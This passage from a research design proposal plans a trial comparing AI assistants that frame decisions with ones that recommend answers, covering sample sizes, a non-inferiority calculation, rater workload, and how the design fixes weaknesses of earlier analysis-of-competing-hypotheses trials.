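| Eight decisions, AI wrong in four | 115 | 460 |
| The same, with a stricter standard for three comparisons | 154 | 616 |
| Ten decisions, AI wrong in two, same stricter standard | 260 | 1,040 |

The stricter standard reduces the risk of a false positive when researchers make three main comparisons, such as framing versus no help, framing versus recommending, and framing with versus without a late recommendation. Recruiting about 616 people is realistic for a trial with the public but ambitious for one with professionals, given that the sepsis trial recruited 228 physicians.

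The last row matters because people may stop trusting an assistant that is wrong half the time. A trial in which the assistant is right in half the cases and wrong in the other half measures both situations efficiently, and researchers can then calculate the results for an assistant that is right 80 or 90 per cent of the time. This calculation only works if people would treat the more accurate assistant the same way, which they may not. Researchers could help test this by giving a smaller group an assistant that is usually right.

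Researchers would need a larger trial to show that framing loses none of the benefit of good advice, because failing to find a difference doesn't prove there isn't one. They would have to choose the largest loss they would accept, say 5 percentage points. If people in both arms decided correctly in 85 per cent of the cases where the assistant was right, the trial would need about 206 people in each arm to rule out a larger loss.

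Scoring the framings would take relatively little time. Marcoci and colleagues' raters completed 64 reports in four working days, or about 16 a day. At that speed, seven raters scoring 40 framings each would need about 18 person-days in total.

### What the design repairs

Most of the trial's features respond to a specific weakness in the intelligence trials.

| Weakness | Feature that addresses it |
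|---|---|
| The Zuma trial had only 25 analysts in each group | At least 154 people in each arm |
| It used a single problem | About 40 cases, with a random selection for each person |
| Many in the control group drew a matrix too | An unaided arm with no instructions about method, and a record of any notes people make |
| Most analysts didn't apply ACH as taught | The assistant supplies the finished framing |
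| The task listed every hypothesis | An important option is missing from one case |
| ACH itself ends in a verdict | Separate arms for framing and recommending |
| The problems concerned only facts | Two cases that depend on values |

People may learn less when the assistant supplies the framing, because they don't rate the evidence themselves. Researchers could add a fifth arm in which people build the framing with the assistant's help. This would require another 154 participants.

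A single session also can't show how people behave once they are used to an assistant. Zhang found that overreliance grew with repeated use, and people who read framings every day might also start to skim them or stop adding their own options. Researchers could invite the same participants back after a month of regular use and remove an option again.
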